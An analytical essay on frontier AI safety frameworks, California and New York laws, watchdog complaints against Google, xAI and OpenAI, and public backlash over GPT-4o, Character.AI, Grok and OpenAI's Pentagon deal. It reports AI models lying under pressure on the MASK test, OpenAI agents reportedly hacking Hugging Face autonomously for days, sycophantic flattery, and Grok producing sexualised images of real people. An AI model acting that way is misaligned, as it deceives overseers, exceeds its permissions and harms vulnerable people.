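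Under the old policy, a finding like that would probably have obliged Anthropic to protect its models against state-backed thieves or stop. Under the new one it must pursue security research, log and monitor its critical development work, test its models' behaviour and safeguards, and publish a report for outsiders to review. Karnofsky had said that the line was close and that the company would find it easier to be honest about it once honesty cost less. The critics can reply that Anthropic removed the rule nine months before it would have mattered. (Anthropic did postpone its next big training run that month, but not because this rule required it.)

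The new policy relies on public goals instead of binding limits. One goal was to build an internal system that could find ways around the biological and chemical classifiers at least as well as all the outsiders Anthropic pays to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it completed this in October, almost three months early. The goal was specific and had a deadline, like the egg pledges that food companies mostly kept. But Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself. Another goal, which it met by April, was only to launch some ambitious security projects.

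### Turning promises into duties

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires developers that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must explain any significant change to the framework within 30 days and publish a report with each new model. They must tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

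A large developer could easily afford that fine, but a lawsuit would bring bad publicity and might force the company to hand over internal records. Stelling and colleagues note that what legally counts as violating a framework is still unclear. If a company has written that it "may" pause, a court can hardly find that it broke the law by not pausing. A watchdog group has already accused OpenAI of a breach.

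New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It follows SB 53 closely, but gives companies only 72 hours to report a serious incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. The legislature's original bill would also have banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the ban's removal. The final law mostly requires companies to publish safety frameworks, follow them and report incidents.

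The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose. Developers can show they comply by following a code of practice, published in July 2025, under which they give regulators a framework and a report on each model. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Most leading American developers signed the code, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Regulators can challenge the substance of a framework, but campaigners will find it hard to tell whether regulators do, because the public may never see the full reports.

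These laws deal mainly with policy-practice decoupling, but they may also encourage companies to promise less. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties. Stelling and colleagues considered it less comprehensive than the company's voluntary policy. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that Nathan Calvin of Encode, the advocacy group that OpenAI subpoenaed, complained that the framework contained no binding provisions on models Anthropic uses internally. A lawyer would advise a company to keep its enforceable promises short. If other companies follow Anthropic's approach, regulators will enforce weaker documents than the ones the companies advertise.

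### Safety promises as a case against regulation

Some critics think that frameworks do harm even when companies follow them, because companies can use them to argue that regulation is unnecessary. Some evidence supports this. In August 2025 OpenAI asked California's governor to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the European code or a safety agreement with the federal government. The federal agreements were voluntary, so a company could have used one to avoid a state requirement.

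Anthropic's record is mixed. In 2024 it asked California legislators to weaken SB 1047, an AI safety bill, so that the state could not penalise a developer before any harm had occurred. After legislators amended the bill, Anthropic said that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the governor vetoed it. The company endorsed a later California bill, SB 53, the following year. In 2026 Anthropic's draft of a federal bill leaked. Mowshowitz judged the draft not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

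Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the criticism at length and listed decisions that had cost the company money, including its support for SB 53. Mowshowitz accepted that these decisions had been costly. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for legislation that went well beyond existing American laws. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the principles include mandatory independent testing and regulators with the power to block both public releases and internal training.

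That proposal is hard to reconcile with the claim that Anthropic uses safety language only to avoid regulation. But a company can support strict rules in principle and still bargain for weaker ones in a particular bill, so its lobbying on actual legislation is better evidence than its essays. Frameworks also made regulation easier in one respect. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require much of what the leading companies were already doing, as Karnofsky had hoped in 2023. He concedes that no government has come close to requiring the ambitious safeguards or conditional pauses he also had in mind.

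### Letting outsiders check

Even a well-written law depends on someone finding out when a company has broken its promise. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an independent reviewer examine whether each developer is following its own framework. The reviewer might read internal documents, interview staff and publish some of the findings. The paper acknowledges that a review would cost money, could embarrass the company and would create a security risk, because the reviewer would see sensitive information. Accountants and safety inspectors in other industries face similar problems and have found ways to manage them.

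A review like this would make it much harder for a company to test a model late without disclosing it, but would not help if the company ran the wrong tests. Anthropic already promises a review by an outside party about once a year, but limits it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could therefore confirm that the company had published every report on time without asking whether its safeguards worked.

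Anthropic has a separate process for reviewing the substance of its risk reports, which set out how dangerous it thinks its models are. Outside experts must review a report only if Anthropic has a highly capable model and has also heavily redacted the public version. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, has been able to demand such a review and veto the choice of reviewer. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see an almost complete text and may publish their disagreements. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August is well over 70 pages long. Mowshowitz reports that METR questioned the methods behind a risk report but agreed that the risk was low. METR helped invent these policies, so it is not a complete outsider, but its willingness to criticise the methods in public is a good sign.

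SB 53 does not require developers to accept a compliance review. An earlier draft would have required annual independent audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed that provision before passing the bill.

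## Campaigns over missing safety reports at Google DeepMind, xAI and OpenAI

No official reviewer checks whether developers follow their safety promises, so small watchdog groups and a few reporters have taken on the job. In 2025 and 2026 they accused Google, xAI and OpenAI of breaking safety promises the companies had published. Such complaints should be easy to satisfy, because the company has already publicly agreed to the demand and finishing a report is much less of a burden than postponing a launch.

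The Midas Project, one of the groups OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025, does much of the checking on companies' safety commitments. In February 2025, at the deadline companies had accepted at the Seoul summit, it released a tracker of what all sixteen original signatories had done (The Midas Project, 2025). The group found that most, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not kept every part of the promise. It also runs Watchtower, a dashboard of changes to companies' safety policies and apparent breaches.

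METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the frameworks that companies have published. In March 2025 it included both Meta and xAI. Publishing a document was enough to get a company onto METR's list, but the Midas Project also required the document to do everything the company had promised.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025 Google let anyone use Gemini 2.5 Pro for free. It was arguably the most capable model any company had released, and Google published nothing about its safety testing. On 3 April the head of product for Gemini said there was no model card because the company considered the release "experimental".

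Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported on 9 April, in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, that the omission appeared to break promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits. Google told *Fortune* that it had tested the model before release, but would not say whether the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had taken part.

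Google published the model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, alongside a "preview" version that was essentially the same model. Fortune reported that an AI governance expert found the six-page card meagre and worrisome. Google called any suggestion that it had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate" and promised a fuller technical report with the final version.

The first card did not mention outside testers. On 28 April Google added that "third party external testers" had been involved, without naming them. According to PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, Google had published more technical reports by June but still had not named the testers or disclosed whether any government had taken part.

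Whether Google broke its word depends on which commitment is meant. At Seoul it agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it, and it said it had done so. Even PauseAI accuses it of violating only the spirit of that commitment. But Google also agreed to explain how governments and other outsiders were involved in its assessments, "if at all", and it declined to answer when reporters asked about this. Calling the model experimental is a weak defence, because a model that anyone can use for free can do the same harm with or without that label.

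PauseAI wants to halt development of the most powerful AI, but its protest outside Google DeepMind's London office on 30 June was about this much narrower complaint. The group expected more than 100 people, and PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* describes the event as its biggest yet. Its British members also emailed their MPs. On 29 August PauseAI's British branch released an open letter from 60 parliamentarians, including the former defence secretary Des Browne and the digital-rights campaigner Beeban Kidron. The signatories complained about the "minimal" model card and Google's refusal to confirm whether government agencies had tested the model.

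Google DeepMind told Fortune (2025) that it stood by its testing and reporting and was keeping its Seoul commitments. It added that its models undergo checks by the UK institute and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". This answered the question from April, but it implied that the institute had tested the model before release. Google DeepMind had not given the institute access by then, so any testing must have happened after the model was public.

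The campaign did not change the launch. It may not have produced the model card either, because Google had attributed the missing card to the model's experimental label and published one when it moved to the preview version. The later disclosures are better evidence of influence. Google mentioned outside testers only after critics noticed the omission, and confirmed the institute's role on the day the parliamentarians published their letter. It is unknown whether either disclosure affected how Google tests its models.

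### xAI misses its own deadline

xAI met the Seoul deadline in February 2025 with an eight-page draft. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, describes the draft as largely placeholders. xAI gave itself until 10 May to publish a finished version, then let the date pass. The Midas Project noticed, and the news spread quickly through outlets such as Dataconomy, where Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported it within four days. 512 Pixels' *xAI Has Failed to Publish Final Version of Its Safety Policy* quotes a TechCrunch report that mentioned the missed deadline together with complaints that xAI's chatbot, Grok, would undress women in photographs.

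This publicity did little to hurry xAI. It released Grok 4 in July, without a safety report, according to Fortune (2025). xAI had never joined the White House commitment to publish such reports, but at the Seoul summit it had promised to disclose what its models could do and which uses were inappropriate.

xAI published the finished framework on 20 August, more than three months after its own deadline, along with a model card for Grok 4. The watchdogs deserve only part of the credit. The European Union's rules for general-purpose models had begun to apply that month, and xAI had just signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, which requires a framework. xAI had ignored public criticism since May, so the regulator probably had more influence.

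Campaigners had wanted xAI to set the limits on risk it promised at Seoul. In the August document, xAI (2025) described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize" and dropped the draft's thresholds for dangerous capabilities. It did set a firm limit on lying, committing not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model will lie under pressure.

Gallagher reports that about a week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model that exceeded the limit, scoring 71.9 percent on the test. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher answers that the danger of losing control is, if anything, greater with models that act on their own, as coding models often do. Her argument is stronger, and xAI could have written an exemption for coding models into the framework the week before if it had intended one.

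This is an unusually clear example of policy-practice decoupling, since the rule, the score and the release are all public. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent, just within the limit. That is little reassurance, because the model still lied in almost half the cases.

xAI was much more punctual once California required a framework. On 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, xAI issued a new version and declared that it complied with the law. Another followed in xAI (2026), effective 30 June.

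### GPT-5.3-Codex and the first complaint under SB 53

OpenAI published its report on time, releasing a system card alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in the first week of February 2026. In the card, OpenAI said this was its first launch rated High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. It had no definitive proof that the model was that capable and applied the rating as a precaution. It also said it was "activating the associated safeguards".

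The Midas Project concluded that OpenAI had left out some of the safeguards. Under the framework, a High rating in cybersecurity called for safeguards against misalignment, meaning measures to catch a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. Gallagher points out that OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 of the card that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. Because SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law.

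OpenAI answered that its critics had misread the framework, though it admitted the wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require the extra safeguards only when a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The company said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in its tests, and that its internal safety group agreed (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). But it also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

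The Midas Project replied that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already topped global rankings for completing long tasks on its own. Nathan Calvin of Encode read the same documents and found nothing ambiguous in them. Gallagher reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion.

Even if OpenAI's reading of its framework is accepted, the company knew before the launch that others might read it differently, because it put a clarification in the system card. It could lawfully have amended the framework's wording before releasing the model. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the apparent violation "especially embarrassing" because the law lets companies write their own rules and change them.

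The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny any investigation. OpenAI kept GPT-5.3-Codex on the market. No published account up to December 2026 reports a fine, lawsuit or formal finding under SB 53 over the model.

The dispute resumed in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The models reportedly worked on their own for days, which clearly counts as long-range autonomy. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, quotes Johnston asking "where are the safeguards now". The hack does not prove him right about February, because the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, not GPT-5.3-Codex. But OpenAI could no longer use the same defence for its newer models.

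Johnston and Calvin also argued that the models seemed to have reached Critical, the framework's highest level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had defined adequate safeguards. Johnston conceded that the wording was open to dispute, since a model must find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" to qualify. OpenAI did not answer *Fortune*'s questions about the rating, but said it was conducting a review with outside advisers and would publish the results.

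California did act over the hack. At the end of September, the attorney general's office announced a subpoena and said it was also monitoring AI companies' general compliance with state law (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Bonta filed a complaint in November, but its title page does not cite SB 53. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the hack fell outside SB 53, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, considered the gap a mistake. One likely reason for the gap is that the law concentrates on catastrophes, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage.

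Bonta's case still resembles the Midas Project's complaint, in that the California Department of Justice accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies and of misleading the public about its safeguards. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from those practices, the Associated Press reported. If a court agrees, a broken safety promise could be costly in California even when SB 53 doesn't apply.

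In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). OpenAI had not done so in February, when the only pressure came from a watchdog's complaint.

### Reports that arrive on time

The Midas Project's records, together with the companies' own documents, make it possible to compare releases up to early 2026.

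| Model | Public release | Safety report | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 22 days later | Late, and silent at first on outside testers |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | Late |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Late August 2025 | With the release | Score broke xAI's own limit |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Early February 2026 | With the release | Some promised safeguards apparently missing |
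| Gemini 3 Deep Think (update) | 12 February 2026 | None found; Google pointed to an older model's | Large gain in performance without a new report |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | A week after Deep Think | With the release | None about timing |

By early 2026, all three companies were publishing reports with new models, and most complaints had shifted from missing reports to what the reports contained. Campaigners may have helped bring this about, but SB 53 had made such reports compulsory by then. The fact that Google published Gemini 3.1 Pro's model card promptly therefore doesn't show that it had learned from the 2025 protests.

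Google's handling of Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini spends longer on hard problems, shows how a company can still avoid a report. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". The February 2026 version of Deep Think scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the model's existing evaluations applied. Google later added that it had run further safety tests and that the results supported the launch.

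Gemini 3.1 Pro came out a week later. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model, and that the public had used it for seven days without a report. This is plausible but not certain, because a model can also improve its score by spending longer on each problem. If she is right, the delay was a third as long as the one in 2025, but harder to notice because Google had already published a report that seemed to cover the product.

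### Looking better or being better

Before any of these disputes, Johnston (2023) warned fellow campaigners in *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns* that they might be rewarding the wrong behaviour. He observed that such campaigns work through a company's reputation, which the company can protect by improving its conduct or its image, and improving its image is usually cheaper. He thought it was easy to push companies "to do more to look better, rather than doing more to be better". He compared this with specification gaming, in which an AI system scores well on the goal its designers wrote down without doing what they wanted.

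Johnston's second worry was about attacking companies for partial progress. A campaign against the early safety frameworks was running advertisements that quoted AI leaders' own warnings of catastrophe. He thought the frameworks were inadequate but better than nothing, and that it was useful for executives to speak openly about the danger. Executives might stop doing so if campaigners used their statements against them. Companies might also withhold an imperfect safety policy if publishing it would bring them more criticism than having none.

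Johnston, who had worked on campaigns for cage-free eggs, gave an example from animal welfare. When the restaurant chain Popeyes made a commitment on the treatment of chickens, the charity Mercy For Animals publicly praised it. Johnston doubted that anyone at the charity thought one promise had ended the chain's cruelty. Popeyes and its competitors could see from the praise that they would be better off moving first.

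A commenter defended the advertisements, arguing that if the people running AI laboratories believe their work has a serious chance of causing a catastrophe, the public ought to know and would reasonably ask why they are doing it at all. The commenter thought the outrage comes from the gap between what the leaders believe and what they do, so exposing that gap is fair. Johnston agreed that the public should know about the risk, but objected to using quotations to punish one laboratory for a safety policy, because cooperation over many years depends on rewarding good behaviour. The commenter, who was closer to Johnston's position than to the campaign's, replied that in the campaigners' view the laboratories had already stopped cooperating by building dangerous systems.

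The Google episode fits Johnston's first worry fairly well. After months of criticism, the clearest results were a phrase in a model card and a sentence to the press, and neither gave the British institute access before a launch. But the campaigners had mostly asked for disclosure, so a sincere company would have produced much the same documents. The campaigners could have asked Google to give the institute each new model a fixed number of weeks before release. Google would have found it harder to meet that demand with a few words, but it would also have been less likely to agree to it.

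Besides improving a company's image, safety reports help outsiders spot failures. Critics could catch xAI breaking its limit by comparing its published score with its published rule, and they could challenge OpenAI because it had described its safeguards in the card. The documents did not restrain either launch, but they gave outsiders evidence that was missing when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro.

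That usefulness creates the incentive behind Johnston's second worry. xAI got into trouble over a firm number in its framework, while nobody could show that it had broken a rule about thresholds it "may utilize". A cautious executive might conclude that the next framework should contain no numbers. There is little sign, though, that watchdogs have made these three companies go silent. Google kept publishing model cards, xAI revised its framework twice, and OpenAI asked for a stronger law. But legal duties and the Hugging Face attack also gave them reasons to do so, and may be hiding a chilling effect.

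The three campaigns also mostly criticised companies for breaking promises rather than for making modest ones. The Midas Project's Seoul tracker came closest to the conduct that worried Johnston, because it could list a company that had kept most of its promise among those that fell short.

The commenter's argument is stronger as a claim about what the public deserves to know than as a way to change a launch. None of the companies withdrew the model in dispute. These disputes were about published promises rather than private beliefs, but the appeal to the public was similar. Exposing the gap between promises and practice helped bring in 60 parliamentarians, who could embarrass Google but not compel it to act. In OpenAI's case, the matter reached an attorney general who had the power to act but took no public action until after a much more serious incident.

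Another participant had suggested that one group could praise companies while another attacked them, since radical activists sometimes make moderate demands seem more acceptable. Johnston replied that this might help when the radicals attack the problem, but not when they attack the reform. He recalled that calling cage-free eggs a "scam" had, in his experience, only spread the belief that the change was meaningless. The participant was persuaded and withdrew the suggestion. By the same reasoning, a campaigner should have welcomed xAI's limit on lying when it appeared and criticised the company when it broke the limit a week later.

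## Customer backlash and product scandals, 2025 to 2026

None of the watchdogs' complaints about safety reports got a model withdrawn. Between August 2025 and March 2026, larger and angrier groups got AI companies to bring back an old model, bar children from a product, restrict an image editor and rewrite part of a military contract. Three of those four changes came within about three weeks of the first outcry. The groups wanted very different things. In the first case, customers demanded the return of a model that OpenAI had safety reasons to retire.

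### OpenAI brings back GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed its older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, which many people used for companionship and emotional support as well as for work. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit user who credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. Their post, which accused OpenAI of a bait-and-switch, got 10,000 upvotes. Complaints about the change also filled Sam Altman's question-and-answer session on Reddit. Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, linked the model's return to customers leaving, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how many left.

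OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days, but only for paying customers. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company reversed course within 24 hours, while Platformer dates Altman's announcement to the Sunday, three days after the launch. VentureBeat reported soon afterwards that paying customers could select the model without changing their settings, and that Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. OpenAI was responding to its customers, since no regulator or court had asked for the model's return.

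The reprieve lasted six months. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and it kept to that date. It explained that its newer models now offered more warmth, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure may make the group sound smaller than it was. If OpenAI was counting free users, who could not choose the model, 0.1 percent could still mean hundreds of thousands of people, since ChatGPT had around 900 million weekly users by the estimate in The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*

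Fifteen days barely counts as "plenty of notice". This time the protests did not keep the model in ChatGPT, although OpenAI still let software developers connect to it. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described users trying to recreate what they had lost.

### Pressure against a safety judgement

GPT-4o's admirers liked its warmth, but The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes its style as complacent and people-pleasing. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to the model because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a behavior researchers call sycophancy. Sycophancy is merely irritating when a model praises a bad poem, but it can be dangerous when a delusional or suicidal user wants agreement. OpenAI said it had trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic,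 so moving everyone to the new model would probably have reduced the danger.

Customers' demand for GPT-4o worked against the safer outcome, though it would be too strong to say that they overruled a safety decision. OpenAI had removed several models at once, largely to make ChatGPT simpler, and did not present GPT-4o's removal as a protective measure. Later that August, the parents of a 16-year-old boy who had killed himself in April sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged him. OpenAI denied responsibility. Restoring GPT-4o can't have contributed to his death, but it kept the model available to other people who were attached to it.

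The customers had a reasonable case. Losing a source of comfort overnight can be harmful in itself, and OpenAI says some of them needed time to move creative projects to another model. The company used the six months to give users controls over how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounds. It is unclear whether a company can supply the warmth without the flattery. Customers are poor judges of this, because those most attached to a flattering model will complain the loudest when it is removed.

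### Character.AI bans open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI lets people create chatbots with invented personalities and talk to them for as long as they like. In October 2024 the mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who had killed himself, sued the company over his relationship with one of its chatbots. More families sued over the next year. Character.AI added parental controls and a separate model for teenagers, but still let them chat with its bots.

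The company changed its position a year after the first suit, announcing on 29 October 2025 that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). The deadline was 25 November, with limits on chatting time until then (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots*).

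Parents applied most of the pressure, through lawsuits. In May 2025 a federal judge had refused to dismiss most of the first case, which left Character.AI facing a possible trial and damages. Lawmakers added pressure the day before the announcement, when US senators introduced a bill to ban companion chatbots for minors. No court had ordered the company to act and the bill was not law, so the company was responding to threats. The bill was probably not decisive, because a company is unlikely to plan such a large change overnight and the lawsuits had been building for a year.

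The teenagers who used the product had not asked for this change. In KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, warns that some might harm themselves if they lost their AI companions too quickly. Her argument also gives some support to the adults who wanted GPT-4o back, though it is more about how a company should withdraw such a product than whether it should.

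eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, lists the ban as in force from 25 November and describes a restricted version for teenagers with a two-hour daily limit. The ban is only as good as the company's ability to tell a 15-year-old from an adult. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) found child-safety advocates praising the decision while others questioned the planned age checks. How many minors still get through is unknown. Even so, Character.AI gave up its main feature for a whole group of users, which is a larger sacrifice than a new policy or a committee.

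### xAI restricts Grok's image editing

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that it produced thousands of sexualised images within 24 hours. Critics had complained about a much smaller number of similar images in May, but xAI had not stopped Grok from producing them.

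Governments applied much of the pressure. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child abuse images online, discovered criminal images of girls aged 11 to 13 that appeared to come from Grok. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that the British government told Ofcom, the media regulator, to consider every option, including an effective ban on X.

On 9 January 2026 xAI limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers. Payment details could in theory help to identify abusers, but Fortune (2026) reported that experts, regulators and victims did not accept the restriction as a solution. The Verge found that it applied when someone tagged Grok in a public post, but free accounts could still digitally undress people through Grok's website, its app and an edit button on X.

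Five days later X announced a stricter rule. Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) confirms that the rule also covered paying users. X also said it would stop people generating such images from scratch, but only in countries where they were illegal.

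Outsiders tested the new rule within a day. Matthews (2026) reported that journalists at The Verge could still edit images, and that Paul Bouchaud, a researcher at the nonprofit AI Forensics, could still make photorealistic nudity on Grok's separate website. TechSpot noted that some requests in Britain were refused while others got through on X's apps and websites.

Reuters ran a larger test, described in Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026), in which nine reporters gave Grok dozens of controlled prompts after the new limits. Grok still produced sexualised images. The test shows that the safeguards were unreliable weeks after X announced them, but not how often ordinary users succeeded. According to the Reuters report, carried by LexisNexis, xAI did not answer detailed questions and repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies".

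Several officials were less concerned by then. The British government claimed vindication. Ofcom welcomed the changes but kept its investigation open, and Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks on Grok. The European Commission opened an inquiry on 26 January. xAI had restricted the images mainly in public posts and left much of Grok's ability to make them in place. The limits helped women whose harassers had been posting fake pictures in replies to them, but gave much less protection against people making the pictures in private.

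### QuitGPT and the Pentagon agreement

The campaign to boycott ChatGPT began before OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* traces the campaign to political donations by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to the US immigration agency's use of an OpenAI model to screen job applicants' résumés. In February 2026 the boycott's organisers claimed about 17,000 pledges.

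The backlash grew much larger after 27 February. That day the Pentagon moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk for insisting on bans on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's two limits and that its contract protected them. Many customers suspected OpenAI of taking Anthropic's business by accepting looser terms. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees also signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

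OpenAI changed course after three days. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Altman had approached the Pentagon and that the two sides had agreed on new wording but not yet formally signed it. Altman wrote in a memo to staff, which he also made public, that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" and that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy" (Fortune, 2026).

### How many people left

The organisers' figures are hard to interpret. In early March, Gizmodo found a counter on the campaign's website claiming, without a source, that 1,513,922 people had joined. MediaPost's *#QuitGPT Is A Real Protest* reported a claim that 2.5 million people had taken some action, and that 1.5 million of them had cancelled paid subscriptions. Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* later reported a total of four million.

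According to a February footnote on QuitGPT's website, the count included people who had only shared the campaign on social media. The later total also drew on social media shares, so both could include people who kept paying for ChatGPT. Even on the generous assumption that 1.5 million people canceled a $20 monthly plan, OpenAI would lose about $360 million a year, less than 2 percent of the $20 billion in annual revenue that The Algorithmic Bridge attributes to it.

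Independent data confirm that people were angry, but suggest that most of them kept using ChatGPT. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) uses estimates from the market research firm Sensor Tower. On 28 February, Americans deleted the ChatGPT app almost four times as often as the day before, and one-star reviews rose nearly ninefold. The number of Americans using the app fell 13 percent that day. But it was a Saturday, when people probably use ChatGPT less anyway, and the decline over the whole week was only 2 percent. Worldwide use rose 3 percent on the Monday.

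The anger lasted more than a week. Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026) cites further Sensor Tower figures showing that uninstalls were 413 percent higher in March than a year earlier, and 132 percent higher in April. Some of that increase came from ChatGPT having more users. Deleting the app also doesn't cancel a subscription, so these figures can't confirm the organisers' claim.

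Anthropic clearly gained. Its app, Claude, reached the top of Apple's American download chart on 28 February. According to Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), Claude's share of the American chatbot market rose from 1.5 percent in January to 13.1 percent in April, while ChatGPT's fell from 45.3 to 38.1 percent. The boycott can't explain all of this growth. EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI*, which relies on card payments by about 28 million Americans, shows that new Claude subscriptions rose most steeply between late January and the end of February, almost entirely before OpenAI's deal. Anthropic had launched popular new products in those weeks, and its dispute with the Pentagon was already in the news.

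### What the new wording changed

OpenAI has published only extracts of its contract with the Department of War (the government's current name for the Department of Defense), in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). This comparison draws on those extracts and OpenAI's account of them.

| Subject | 28 February | 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information", as consistent with existing law | The system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals" |
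| Personal data bought from companies | Not mentioned | The Pentagon "understands" the limit to cover deliberate tracking with such data |
| Agencies such as the NSA | Must follow existing intelligence law | May not use the service without a new agreement, according to OpenAI |
| Autonomous weapons | The system may not direct them independently where law or policy requires human control | No new wording |

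The clause on purchased data is the most important addition. American companies sell records of people's movements, purchases and searches, and a government agency may be able to buy what it would otherwise need a warrant to collect. Understanding AI's *The Pentagon's bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained* cites a report that the Defense Intelligence Agency had bought Americans' phone location data without a warrant and considered this legal. AI makes such data more revealing because it can assemble scattered details into a full picture of a person's life (Fortune, 2026). The original agreement allowed "all lawful purposes", so it might have permitted buying and analysing the data if doing so was lawful.

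Charlie Bullock, the lawyer at LawAI who later criticised Google's Pentagon contract, thought the new language on surveillance seemed a significant improvement. The best evidence for this is that purchased data appears to have been central to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, according to Tech Policy Press. OpenAI had therefore won a written limit on one of the most contentious uses, while the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for demanding limits.

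Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, agreed that the wording was better but thought the government could easily get around it. In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), she focuses on the word "intentionally". If an analyst searched a large set of messages for a foreign suspect and also got information about hundreds of Americans, the Pentagon could argue that it had not intentionally monitored them. She also doubts the opening phrase, "Consistent with applicable laws", because it can be read as banning only what the law already bans, and the Pentagon initially decides what that is.

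Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the US Army, found other gaps. The main surveillance statute's definition of surveillance excludes the analysis of purchased data, and "tracking" might mean following someone over time, so a single search would not count. He also wondered why the contract states what the Pentagon "understands" instead of prohibiting the conduct. The EFF had called similar qualifiers in the original text "weasel words".

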